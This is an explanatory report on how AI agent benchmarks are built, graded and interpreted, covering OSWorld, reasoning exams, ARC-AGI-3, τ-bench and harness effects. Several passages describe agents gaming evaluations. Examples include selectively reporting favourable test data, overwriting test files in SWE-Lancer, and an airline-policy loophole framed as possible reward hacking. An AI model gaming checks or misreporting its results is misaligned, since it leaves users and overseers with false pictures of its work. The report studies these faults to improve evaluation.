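The best scores on OSWorld-Pro (77.7%) and the office test (98%) are compatible because the tests differ. The office test gives partial credit, included newer models and uses three of the most familiar programs. OSWorld-Pro uses 31 applications and some unusual versions of Linux. Familiarity seems to matter for some models. Sonnet 5 completed 81.7% of the tasks that combined at least four applications but only 60.8% of those on unfamiliar systems, though GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the unfamiliar ones.

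OSWorld-Pro's tasks may also be less realistic. A language model generated them, and people then removed the ones that were unclear or whose subgoals didn't depend on each other. OSWorld 2.0 reports that generating tasks with a language model often produced implausible files and shallow workflows, so it used the model only as a source of ideas.

### Does writing code count as using a computer?

One OSWorld task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program. An agent can get the same credit by opening a terminal and writing a short script that edits the file.

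Epoch AI found that an agent could complete about 15% of OSWorld tasks using only a terminal. In a further 30%, it could replace much of the intended clicking with commands and scripts. Removing an agent's tool for running code doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the agent can still type commands with the keyboard. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software for editing spreadsheets even though it had no such tool. A higher OSWorld score could therefore mean a model has become better at programming rather than at using graphical programs.

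Agents also used code on longer tasks. In the OSWorld 2.0 analysis, code, files and direct connections to software made up 78% of GPT-5.5's activity. Opus 4.7 split its activity more evenly, with about 37% on code and files and the same share on the graphical interface.

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) argues that agents mostly avoid the interface and that this approach won't carry over to real work in graphical programs. It cites the 20.6% strict score on OSWorld 2.0 and calls larger models and more computation a dead end. The strict score had roughly doubled by September, on a revised version of the tasks, which counts against that prediction. But the increase doesn't show that agents avoid the interface less, because they could have improved by writing better scripts.

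One could reply that users want a finished spreadsheet and don't care whether the agent clicked to produce it. Epoch AI partly agrees, since using a terminal is one way of using a computer and some OSWorld tasks explicitly call for it. Artificial Analysis's results strengthen this argument, because if code gives slightly better results at half the cost, an agent that clicks instead is wasting its user's money.

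The reply doesn't work when an agent can reach the software only through its screen. A tax portal may offer no direct connection to its database, and an old business program may store its records in a format no script can safely edit. The screen can also contain information that the files don't. GPT-5.5 did well on OSWorld 2.0 tasks with structured interfaces but was weaker when a constraint appeared only in the visible steps of the workflow.

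Some shortcuts aren't legitimate ways of doing the task. An agent that changes a website's stored data so that a form appears to have been submitted may satisfy a careless grader, but the form was never submitted. OSWorld 2.0 was checked for such loopholes before its release. Editing a spreadsheet with a script is legitimate, because the user gets the same file as if the agent had edited it by hand.

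Whether a shortcut counts therefore depends on what the score is for. A test used to decide whether to give an agent a batch of spreadsheets should let it write code. If the agent will work in a portal it can use only through the graphical interface, only a test without code is informative. Scores from the two kinds of test shouldn't share a ranking. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, gives agents both mouse control and a shell for running commands on OSWorld 2.0, whereas the main official baselines typically use only the graphical interface. Yutori's leaderboard has separate columns for agents that use the accessibility tree or a coding tool. Fable 5 scored 86.0% without either, although Epoch AI's observation of Sonnet 4 suggests that such a label can't guarantee an agent never typed a command.

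Artificial Analysis avoided this problem by running the same tasks both ways. Its browser results show that the best models can do this kind of office work through the screen, so when they write code instead, it isn't because they can't use the interface. It is still unclear whether this holds for unfamiliar or specialized software, where OSWorld-Pro found larger differences between models.

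## What does a reasoning score measure, and does it predict agentic scores?

Most tests that developers call "reasoning" or "academic" are exams like MMLU but harder, scored only on the final answer. They are much cheaper to run than agentic tests, so it would be useful if their scores predicted which models make good agents.

### Questions with one right answer

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The other five models in its table scored between 92.6% and 95.3%, so about seven questions separated first place from last. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, when Fable 5 scored 94%, Anthropic had already declared the test saturated, meaning it no longer separates the leading models.

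FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. The hardest set, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with definite answers that a program can check. On its second version, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers far more subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts helped to write its 2,500 questions, one of which asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Contributors first had to test their questions on leading models, and the organizers rejected any that the models could answer correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer correctly, and human reviewers chose the final set from these. This selection partly explains the low scores at launch, such as 2.7% for GPT-4o.

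A final-answer question tests only a model's own knowledge and reasoning. The model uses no tools that could fail, and a mistake halfway through does no harm if the model corrects it before answering.

The grader checks only the answer, not whether the reasoning was sound. Phan and colleagues encouraged contributors to change questions that models got right for the wrong reasons, for example by adding more options. In mathematics, the reasoning often matters more than the answer. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous record of 240. If a test asked only for the best bound, a model that guessed 186 would get as much credit as one that had proved it.

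An exam also leaves out most of the work around a hard question, such as choosing it, collecting the data and noticing that an experiment has failed. Phan and colleagues warn that a high score on their exam would not by itself show that a model could do research independently.

Exams can test whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, which matters when an agent has to decide whether to check its work. Phan and colleagues prompted models to give a confidence level with each answer, and found that they often gave high confidence for wrong answers. But OpenAI and Anthropic report only the share of correct answers in their launch tables.

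### What tools add

When Anthropic ran Humanity's Last Exam on Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the model scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% when it could search the web, open pages and run code.

The second score measures a mixture of reasoning, recall, search and calculation. Most of it probably comes from reasoning and recall, since the model scored almost as high without tools. Anthropic didn't test search and code separately, so we can't tell which helped more. The gain of 4.1 percentage points is also a net figure. For example, tools might have corrected the model's answers on about 6% of the questions and introduced errors on about 2%.

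Tools helped the weaker models more. Fable 5 rose from 57.8% to 63.8%, and Opus 5 from 56.6% to 63.6%. Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 shrank from 4.3 points to 1.4. A model can apparently make up for some gaps in its knowledge or reasoning by looking things up or calculating.

The effect of tools varies widely between tests. In Chartography, models read values from specialized charts, such as wind roses and contour maps. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% on it without tools and 86.2% when it could crop the image and run code. On GDP.pdf, which consists of questions about long professional documents, tools made almost no difference (85.4% without and 85.1% with). A Chartography score with tools therefore depends heavily on how well a model uses image-processing software, while Humanity's Last Exam with tools is much closer to an ordinary exam. Readers need the scores with and without tools to tell which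 kind of test they are looking at.

### A reasoning test made of games

ARC-AGI-3, the agentic test that OpenAI lists under "abstract reasoning", requires a model to play unfamiliar games and work out the rules from what happens. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how efficiently AI systems learn new skills, explains the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In an invented example, a player might press a key and see a block move left, then find that the block can't cross a grey line. When the player happens to push the block onto a matching shape, the level ends, which suggests the goal. The next level adds a complication, such as a second block that moves in the opposite direction.

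The foundation says this tests four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting a goal, and planning and carrying out a series of moves. Setting a goal is unusual even in an agentic test, because coding and computer use tasks normally begin with an instruction.

In other ways the games are simpler than most agentic tests. They contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and nothing changes until the player moves. A model needs little specialist knowledge and no skill with professional software. It is therefore fair to call the main difficulty "reasoning", even though the test is agentic.

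The score measures how efficiently the model acts. Ten people try each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who complete it. If the baseline is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, its score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15.

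Very different performances can therefore earn the same score. A model that matches the human baseline's efficiency but completes only the first three of five levels scores 40% (6/15). A model that completes all five but takes 58% more actions than the baseline also scores about 40% (1/1.58²).

Only actions in the game count toward the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model is not penalized for reasoning between moves, however long it takes. This scoring favors a model that reasons carefully over one that learns by trying everything.

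When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that, with the more favourable harness and maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. Leading models that understood a game generally played it about as efficiently as people do, although the foundation had expected models to need much more exploration even when they solved a game. It cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

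Researchers disagree about what held the earlier models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning. The foundation's report says that models could read the grids well enough, citing an experiment with Opus 4.6. On a variant of one game, the model scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness containing strategies that researchers had written by hand. This shows that it could play that game through the same interface, but it may also have learned from the strategies what to look for. In another game, it still scored 0.0% with the same harness.

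### Do the scores rise together?

If reasoning and agentic work were unrelated abilities, a model's exam results would poorly predict how well it worked as an agent. One way to check is to rank many models on a reasoning test and an agentic test, then calculate the correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Epoch AI calculated the correlation between models' scores on every pair of benchmarks in a set and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs in different categories.

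*Factor analysis* looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain such a pattern. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. If the models that do well on one test also do well on all the others, one number per model is enough to reconstruct most of the table. The analysis finds the weighted combination of tests that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible, then repeats the process on the differences that remain. The studies below mostly use principal component analysis, a closely related method.

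An early study, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), reduced scores on standard benchmarks to a few components. It accurately predicted how GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, from the results of weaker models. HumanEval, which tests writing short functions, had a large weight in the predictions. This was good evidence that chat-style scores contained information about agentic performance, but agents then were much weaker than today's.

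Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and gave each model a single ability score. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how steeply scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now maintains an index built the same way from 41 benchmarks.

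Ho and colleagues tested whether ability predicted METR's time horizons, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation among models held back for checking. GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, so a science exam with no tools predicted an agentic result fairly well. SWE-bench Verified, an agentic test, did worse than guessing the average time horizon for every model. The difference between the two tests' results may be due more to how few models had both scores than to the tests themselves.

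Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that one component, to which every major test contributed positively, accounted for about half the variation in models' benchmark scores. A second component separated models that were good at agentic tests, such as OSWorld and a simulated office job, from those that were good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Claude models, while GPT-5 was at the opposite end, so the component could represent agentic ability or simply Anthropic's priorities. It was also only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models.

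### Why a common factor may not be a single ability

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In what it calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves everything a model does. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they improve them all at once because customers want all of them. The two worlds would produce similar tables of scores.

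Exam and agentic scores can correlate strongly just because both rise over time. Suppose both rise steadily with release date, which explains four fifths of the variation in each, and the remaining variation in one is unrelated to the remaining variation in the other. The correlation between the scores will be 0.8 overall, but zero among models released on the same day.

Benchmark collections often include models released years apart. Epoch AI's time-horizon data covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test of ability would rank those two models in the same order. For this reason, Epoch AI warns that wide ranges of release dates raise its correlations.

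Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that models learn from overlapping collections of text and that developers train for known benchmarks. If every developer trains its models for the same mathematics exam and coding test, the two scores will rise together even if progress on one doesn't help with the other.

Krakauer also compared older and newer models on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs, none of them agentic. The first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The drop could mean abilities are becoming more specialized, but the later group had only four models. With so few, the first component must explain at least a third of the variation.

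The *ADELE technical blog* attributes disagreements between studies of this kind to unsuitable or insufficient tests and models. One study it cites found three factors, and another found one.

### Models that change places

Comparing models from the same period removes much of the effect of time. The table below uses OpenAI's figures from September 2026, with each model at its best effort setting.

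| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 97.6% | 57.2% | 74.1% | 57.9% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | Not given | Not given | 73.8% | 19.1% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 83.0% | Not given | 72.7% | 37.3% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 87.8% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 55.8% | 52.6% |
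| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 73.2% | 63.6% | 73.7% | 52.6% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 87.8% | 63.8% | 69.9% | 44.5% | 21.4% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash came second on GPQA Diamond and last on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Across all six models, the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.06, which might suggest that reasoning and agentic ability are largely unrelated.

But the correlation between DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 is even lower, at 0.03, although both test agentic coding. On GPQA Diamond and on DeepSWE, the models' scores are so close together that small differences decide the order. Rankings agree better where scores are further apart. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a correlation of 0.62 with FrontierMath and 0.90 with Terminal-Bench-Science, each based on five models. These samples are far too small to settle the question, but the results are consistent with the idea that tests agree more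 when the work is similar.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are a clearer case. Sol beat Opus 5 by almost 10 points on FrontierMath and by 2 on ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from a few examples without taking any actions. Opus 5 beat Sol by 15 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and by 30.2% to 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles do require actions. For this pair at least, the ARC-AGI-3 result was more like that of an agentic test than an exam.

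Even among exams, the largest gaps don't always favour the same model. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on FrontierMath and the lowest reported score on Humanity's Last Exam. In Anthropic's November table for Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1 scored more than 8 points above Astra on Humanity's Last Exam but 9 points below it on FrontierSWE v2, which tests day-long programming projects. The exam scores would have misled someone choosing between those two models for long programming jobs.

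The results of two other studies seem to conflict. *AgentVQA* (2026) tests models on questions about the kind of images that agents have to interpret. Its ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.59 with the ranking on GPQA Diamond, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on one and fifth on the other. The rankings on *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change state, closely matched those on Artificial Analysis's index of agentic ability.

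The content of the questions may explain the difference. An agent has to keep track of changes in its environment, so a test of that skill should predict agentic results better than a test of graduate chemistry. *AgentVQA* supports this explanation. Its questions about spatial planning ranked 12 models in much the same order as an interactive test of physical tasks did, with a correlation of 0.895. Question-and-answer tests, which cost less to run, may be able to replace some agentic testing if their questions resemble the agent's work closely enough. They would still miss failures that appear only when a model acts, such as failing to complete a booking.

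## How is success decided, and how often is the verdict wrong?

An agentic score summarizes many separate verdicts on whether a trial succeeded, and any kind of grader can get one wrong.

### Programs, models and people as graders

Evaluations usually use code to grade success when a program can check the result, such as a booking in a database. Code is fast and cheap to run, and it gives the same verdict every time. But it can reject good work that isn't in the exact form the grader's author expected. When Anthropic first ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published research results, the model scored 42%. One check required 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness, so no agent could reliably match the expected number. After Anthropic fixed these problems and switched to a less restrictive harness, the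 score rose to 95%.

A faulty grading program can also reward the wrong behaviour. In some of METR's tasks, the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the program passed only agents that exceeded it. Models that ignored the stated target therefore did better than models that stopped there.

A language model can grade work that has many acceptable forms, such as a research report or a reply to an angry customer. It usually follows a rubric, but its grades can vary from one run to the next. Anthropic advises developers to compare the model's grades with those of human experts and to have it grade each quality separately. Anthropic also suggests letting the model answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence, because otherwise it may make something up.

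Human specialists give the most trusted verdicts, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes disagree with each other. Developers therefore mostly use them to check the automated graders. Many tests combine several kinds of grader. For a refund request, a program might check that the refund went through, while a model judges whether the agent explained the decision clearly.

### Grading the result or the route

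A grader can examine the outcome, the transcript or both. Anthropic recommends grading mainly what the agent produced, because agents often find good methods that the test's author didn't think of. A check that requires certain tool calls in a certain order would fail those agents.

The agent's steps matter when the final state leaves out something important. A refund looks the same in the database whether or not the agent confirmed the customer's identity first. The transcript can also reveal cheating. In a pilot study for *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to improve scientific models and reported their own results. On 5 of the 12 tasks they gamed the evaluation, for example by reporting only a favourable part of the test data. In the full study, a second agent ran each submitted model on data the first had never seen, and a third read the transcript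 for misconduct. The auditors had caught every known case from the pilot, and they found no misconduct in the full study.

A grader can catch some harmful actions without reading the transcript by checking more of the final state. Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench, the test of business tasks, divides its checks into objectives and guardrails. Objectives are conditions the agent has to bring about, such as a new entry in a sales record. Guardrails are conditions that hold at the start and the agent must not break. An agent that breaks a guardrail gets zero for the task, however many objectives it completed.

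### Two conditions for a meaningful grade

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions a test must meet. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the test is supposed to measure. A task that has a shortcut or is impossible fails this condition. *Outcome validity* means that the grade correctly shows whether the agent did the task.

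In an audit of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. All ten had shortcomings in how their developers reported results, and eight had weaknesses in design or implementation that their developers did not acknowledge. The table lists some of the faults.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | An agent could score 100% without solving any task |
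| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some tasks require no change to the database | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the data, but not its shape or layout in memory | Correctness overstated by about 31 percentage points |
| WebArena | The grader accepts padded answers, and empty ones on some tasks | Scores overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
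| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Changes to websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score understated by 28 percentage points |

The paper's main claim is that such faults can distort scores by up to 100% in relative terms. On SWE-Lancer, for example, an agent that replaced the tests with one that always passes would score 100% without solving any tasks. This is a worst case, not an estimate of the error in published SWE-Lancer scores. The OSWorld figure, by contrast, comes from a real agent, and the KernelBench figure comes from code that agents had already written.

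Even a small error rate can change a ranking when the scores are close. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect fixes. Because of errors like these, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

Developers later fixed some of the faults. OSWorld-Verified came out in the same month as the audit, though it still included tasks on live websites. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test that was not among the ten. Its grader had checked a database log for a particular command, so an agent could pass by including the command even if the database never ran it. The repairs reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

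### How an idle agent can pass and a good one can fail

τ-bench, the customer service test that gave the first section its flight-booking example, has both kinds of fault. The grade depends mainly on the final database. Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct response is to leave the database alone. An agent that never says a word also leaves it alone, and passes.

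Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set (19 of 50) but only 6% of the retail set. An agent that sent the customer the entire database and changed nothing in it would pass slightly more of the airline set, 40%, because a few tasks check only whether the agent's messages contain certain text.

Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing can still catch an agent that makes changes when it shouldn't. An agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline set, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%, so the GPT-4o agent must have failed some tasks that it would have passed by doing nothing. But the final database can't distinguish an agent that correctly applied the policy from one that did nothing. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers publish the score of a trivial agent alongside the others. On the airline set, this would show readers that an agent scoring 50% is only 12 points above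 one that does nothing.

A good agent can also fail because of the simulated customer. *SABER* (2025), which audited the benchmark, found retail tasks in which the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has several cards on file. A careful agent will ask which one. If the script doesn't specify the card, the simulated customer has to choose, and if it chooses the wrong one, the final database won't match the answer key.

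The customer can also forget part of the request. Suppose the script calls for two changes to a pending order, but the customer mentions the second only after the agent has made the first. The store allows only one modification per order, so the agent can no longer pass. The agent could have asked first whether the customer wanted anything else, but the customer might have wrongly said no.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes from work on τ-bench that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares human and simulated customers on the benchmark and has them rate the agent after each conversation. These ratings can show that a conversation was confusing or unpleasant even when it ended with the right database entry.

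Some of the answer keys were wrong too. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems. Some keys contain the wrong passenger details, and others require the agent to cancel flights in violation of the policy. Some tasks require actions on dates that have already passed.

### The loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes an airline task in which a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later. The policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, so the answer key requires the agent to refuse. However, the policy lets every passenger change cabin, and passengers in other cabins can change their flights. Opus 4.5 therefore decided to upgrade the ticket first and then move the flights. The benchmark marked this as a failure, although the customer would have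 got the new date by paying more.

Anthropic considered the solution legitimate, and the wording of the policy allowed it. The solution also left the customer better off than a refusal would have. Zhu and colleagues' checklist requires an answer key to include every final state a successful agent could reach, but this key included only one.

The argument for the original verdict is that the airline presumably had a reason for its rule. The rule hardly restricts anyone if an agent can upgrade a ticket, move the flights and then downgrade the ticket. Anthropic itself notes that in other contexts, finding a way around an intended limit could count as *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a rule or goal in a way its author didn't intend.

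Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic's report of a follow-up test, in which the model stopped using such loopholes when the policy explicitly said it was meant to prevent any route to a modification. The failure is therefore better evidence of an incomplete policy than of an agent that couldn't follow one. The result also means that the original task partly measured whether the model guessed the airline's intentions.

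### What the successors changed

τ²-bench, released in 2025, kept the airline and retail tasks and added 114 telecom tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that in these tasks the customer has tools as well, as in a real technical support call where the caller has to change a setting on their own phone. This is more realistic, but it gives the simulated customer more ways to make a mistake.

SABER corrected and clarified the faulty tasks in a version called τ-Bench Verified. Princeton HAL removed all 24 flawed airline tasks and reports results on the remaining 26. Removing tasks is quicker than repairing them, but each remaining task then counts for almost 4 percentage points, so one lucky or unlucky trial changes the score more.

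In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released τ³-bench with corrections from outside audits and from users of the benchmark, including Anthropic. The corrections replaced wrong answers, clarified ambiguous tasks and tightened the grading. Scores from before and after the corrections are not directly comparable.

τ³-bench also added a banking test in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. It still grades the final database, but the correct outcome may require several changes, such as freezing a card, opening a dispute and issuing a temporary credit. An idle agent can't pass a task like that. At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks, or 40% when it received the right documents at the start.

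Other benchmarks have needed similar repairs. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Most of the agents its developers retested scored higher on the new version, and one improved by 12.1%, so the old version had apparently been failing agents that should have passed.

### What an Elo rating means

GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, includes work that is hard for a program to grade. One task is to make a touring band's stage plot, a one-page drawing that shows where each musician, amplifier and microphone goes. A program could count the microphones, but it couldn't easily check whether a sound engineer would find the drawing clear.

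Artificial Analysis runs 220 of these tasks, from 44 occupations, as GDPval-AA. A judge receives the task and the files that two models produced, labelled A and B at random, and decides which submission is better. In version 2.1, the judge for each comparison is GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5.

Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, using the same kind of model as Chatbot Arena. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead of *D* points should win this share of comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win:

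1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. On the late November 2026 leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort came first with 1,866, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full came second with 1,857. That 9-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, and each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the two models are effectively tied.

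An Elo gap measures how often one model's work beats another's, not how much better it is. Suppose two models draw stage plots for a band, and both keep putting the drummer in the wrong place. If one model's plots were always slightly neater, it would win nearly every comparison and have a huge Elo lead. The rating also doesn't show whether either model's plots are good enough to use.

Ratings from different versions aren't comparable either. In September, Anthropic reported a rating of 1,853 for Claude Fable 5.1 on version 2. On version 2.1, the same model at the same effort has a rating of 1,767. Claude Opus 5 dropped by a similar amount, from 1,824 to 1,730, so the gap between the two models only grew from 29 to 37 points.

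### How far to trust a model judge

Model judges are more reliable for ranking models than for deciding whether a particular piece of work is good. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested pairwise comparisons on problems with known answers. The resulting rankings agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy, despite the worry that judges reward style. Random errors in individual verdicts can cancel out over many comparisons. But most GDPval tasks have no single correct answer, so it is harder to check whether the result holds for them.

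How often a judge agrees with people depends on the question. The judge in OSWorld-Pro matched people more closely when deciding whether a subgoal was complete than GPT-4 did when choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The order of the replies also affected GPT-4's choices. Artificial Analysis randomizes the order of submissions, which stops such a bias from consistently favouring one model.

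A judge may also overrate work by models from its own family, though using judges from three companies reduces this effect. Models from Meta and Kimi, which have no judge on the panel, took second and third place on the November leaderboard, and no OpenAI model was in the top 15, although one of the judges is OpenAI's. This is only weak evidence against a strong bias, because a biased judge could still have raised the ratings of models from its own family.

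Appearance is harder to separate from substance. If a judge simply picks the better submission, the result depends on how much weight the judge gives to each. AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test of office work, rates presentation and analysis separately. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 on analysis, 2,025 to 1,980, but lost on presentation, 1,495 to 1,572.

A rubric makes these choices explicit, but when an agent must meet every criterion to pass, small judging errors add up. The Legal Agent Benchmark, made by the legal AI company Harvey, has this rule and a median of 56 criteria per task. Fable 5.1 met 91% of the criteria on average but passed 19% of the tasks. If a judge wrongly rejected 1% of criteria at random, flawless work on a task with 56 criteria would pass only 57% of the time (0.99^56).

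A rubric can also leave out something that experts care about. In Harvey's own studies, experts comparing two otherwise thorough documents often rejected the one with invented facts. Artificial Analysis therefore added a separate check to its version of the test. One model objects to claims that the source documents contradict or don't support, and another tries to rebut each objection. If a serious objection survives, the agent gets no credit for the task. Three judges now grade every criterion, which makes a single judge's mistake easier to spot.

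### When no model passes a task

Developers can use scores to find faulty tasks. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is probably broken if a leading model fails it in all of 100 trials. A very high pass rate can also be a warning. In one CVE-Bench task, agents were supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server. They passed every time, and Zhu and colleagues discovered that the agents could pass by contacting the server directly.

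The rule is a good reason to inspect a task, but not to delete it, because some tasks are just hard. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, reviewers found no serious flaw in about 56 of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently. Deleting all 138 would have removed these too, and would have brought scores closer to 100% without any improvement in the models.

Anthropic also recommends checking each task more directly by writing a reference solution and confirming that it passes. ProgramBench comes with such solutions, because each original program should pass its own tests. Anthropic used this check to decide which programs to exclude. Excluding every task that no model had solved would have left nothing, since no model fully rebuilt any program when the benchmark came out.

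## How much of a score comes from the harness, the budget and the machine?

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. It played the same unfamiliar puzzle games under the same scoring rule both times. An agentic score measures a whole system, which includes the model, the harness, the agent's budget, the computer it works on and any safeguards around the model.

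ARC Prize reports that its Standard harness produced the 62.7%, with Astra at maximum effort. Its Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for handling long conversations, produced the 99.9%, with Astra at high effort. Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter at maximum effort, so the difference in effort accounts for almost none of the gap.

### The two settings behind the ARC-AGI-3 gap

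In July, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did surprisingly badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and OpenAI studied why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to two settings in the organisers' harness.

The first concerns *retained reasoning*. Before each move, the model writes private reasoning about how the game works and what to try next. The organisers' harness deleted this reasoning after every move and kept only a record of past moves with brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The second concerns *compaction*, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The harness instead dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about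 a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize later ran Astra at every effort level in both harnesses. The table gives each run's score and its total cost to the nearest $100.

| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
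| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the adapter. Astra did far better in the adapter with effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. If "none" turns private reasoning off, the adapter run had no reasoning to retain, so the gap must come mostly from how the two harnesses keep the record of earlier play. More effort tended to make a run cheaper, perhaps because a model that thinks longer before each move needs fewer moves.

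OpenAI considers its settings fairer because it trains its models with them and uses them in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The human baseline partly supports this argument, since the people who played the games could remember why they made their last move. ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down.

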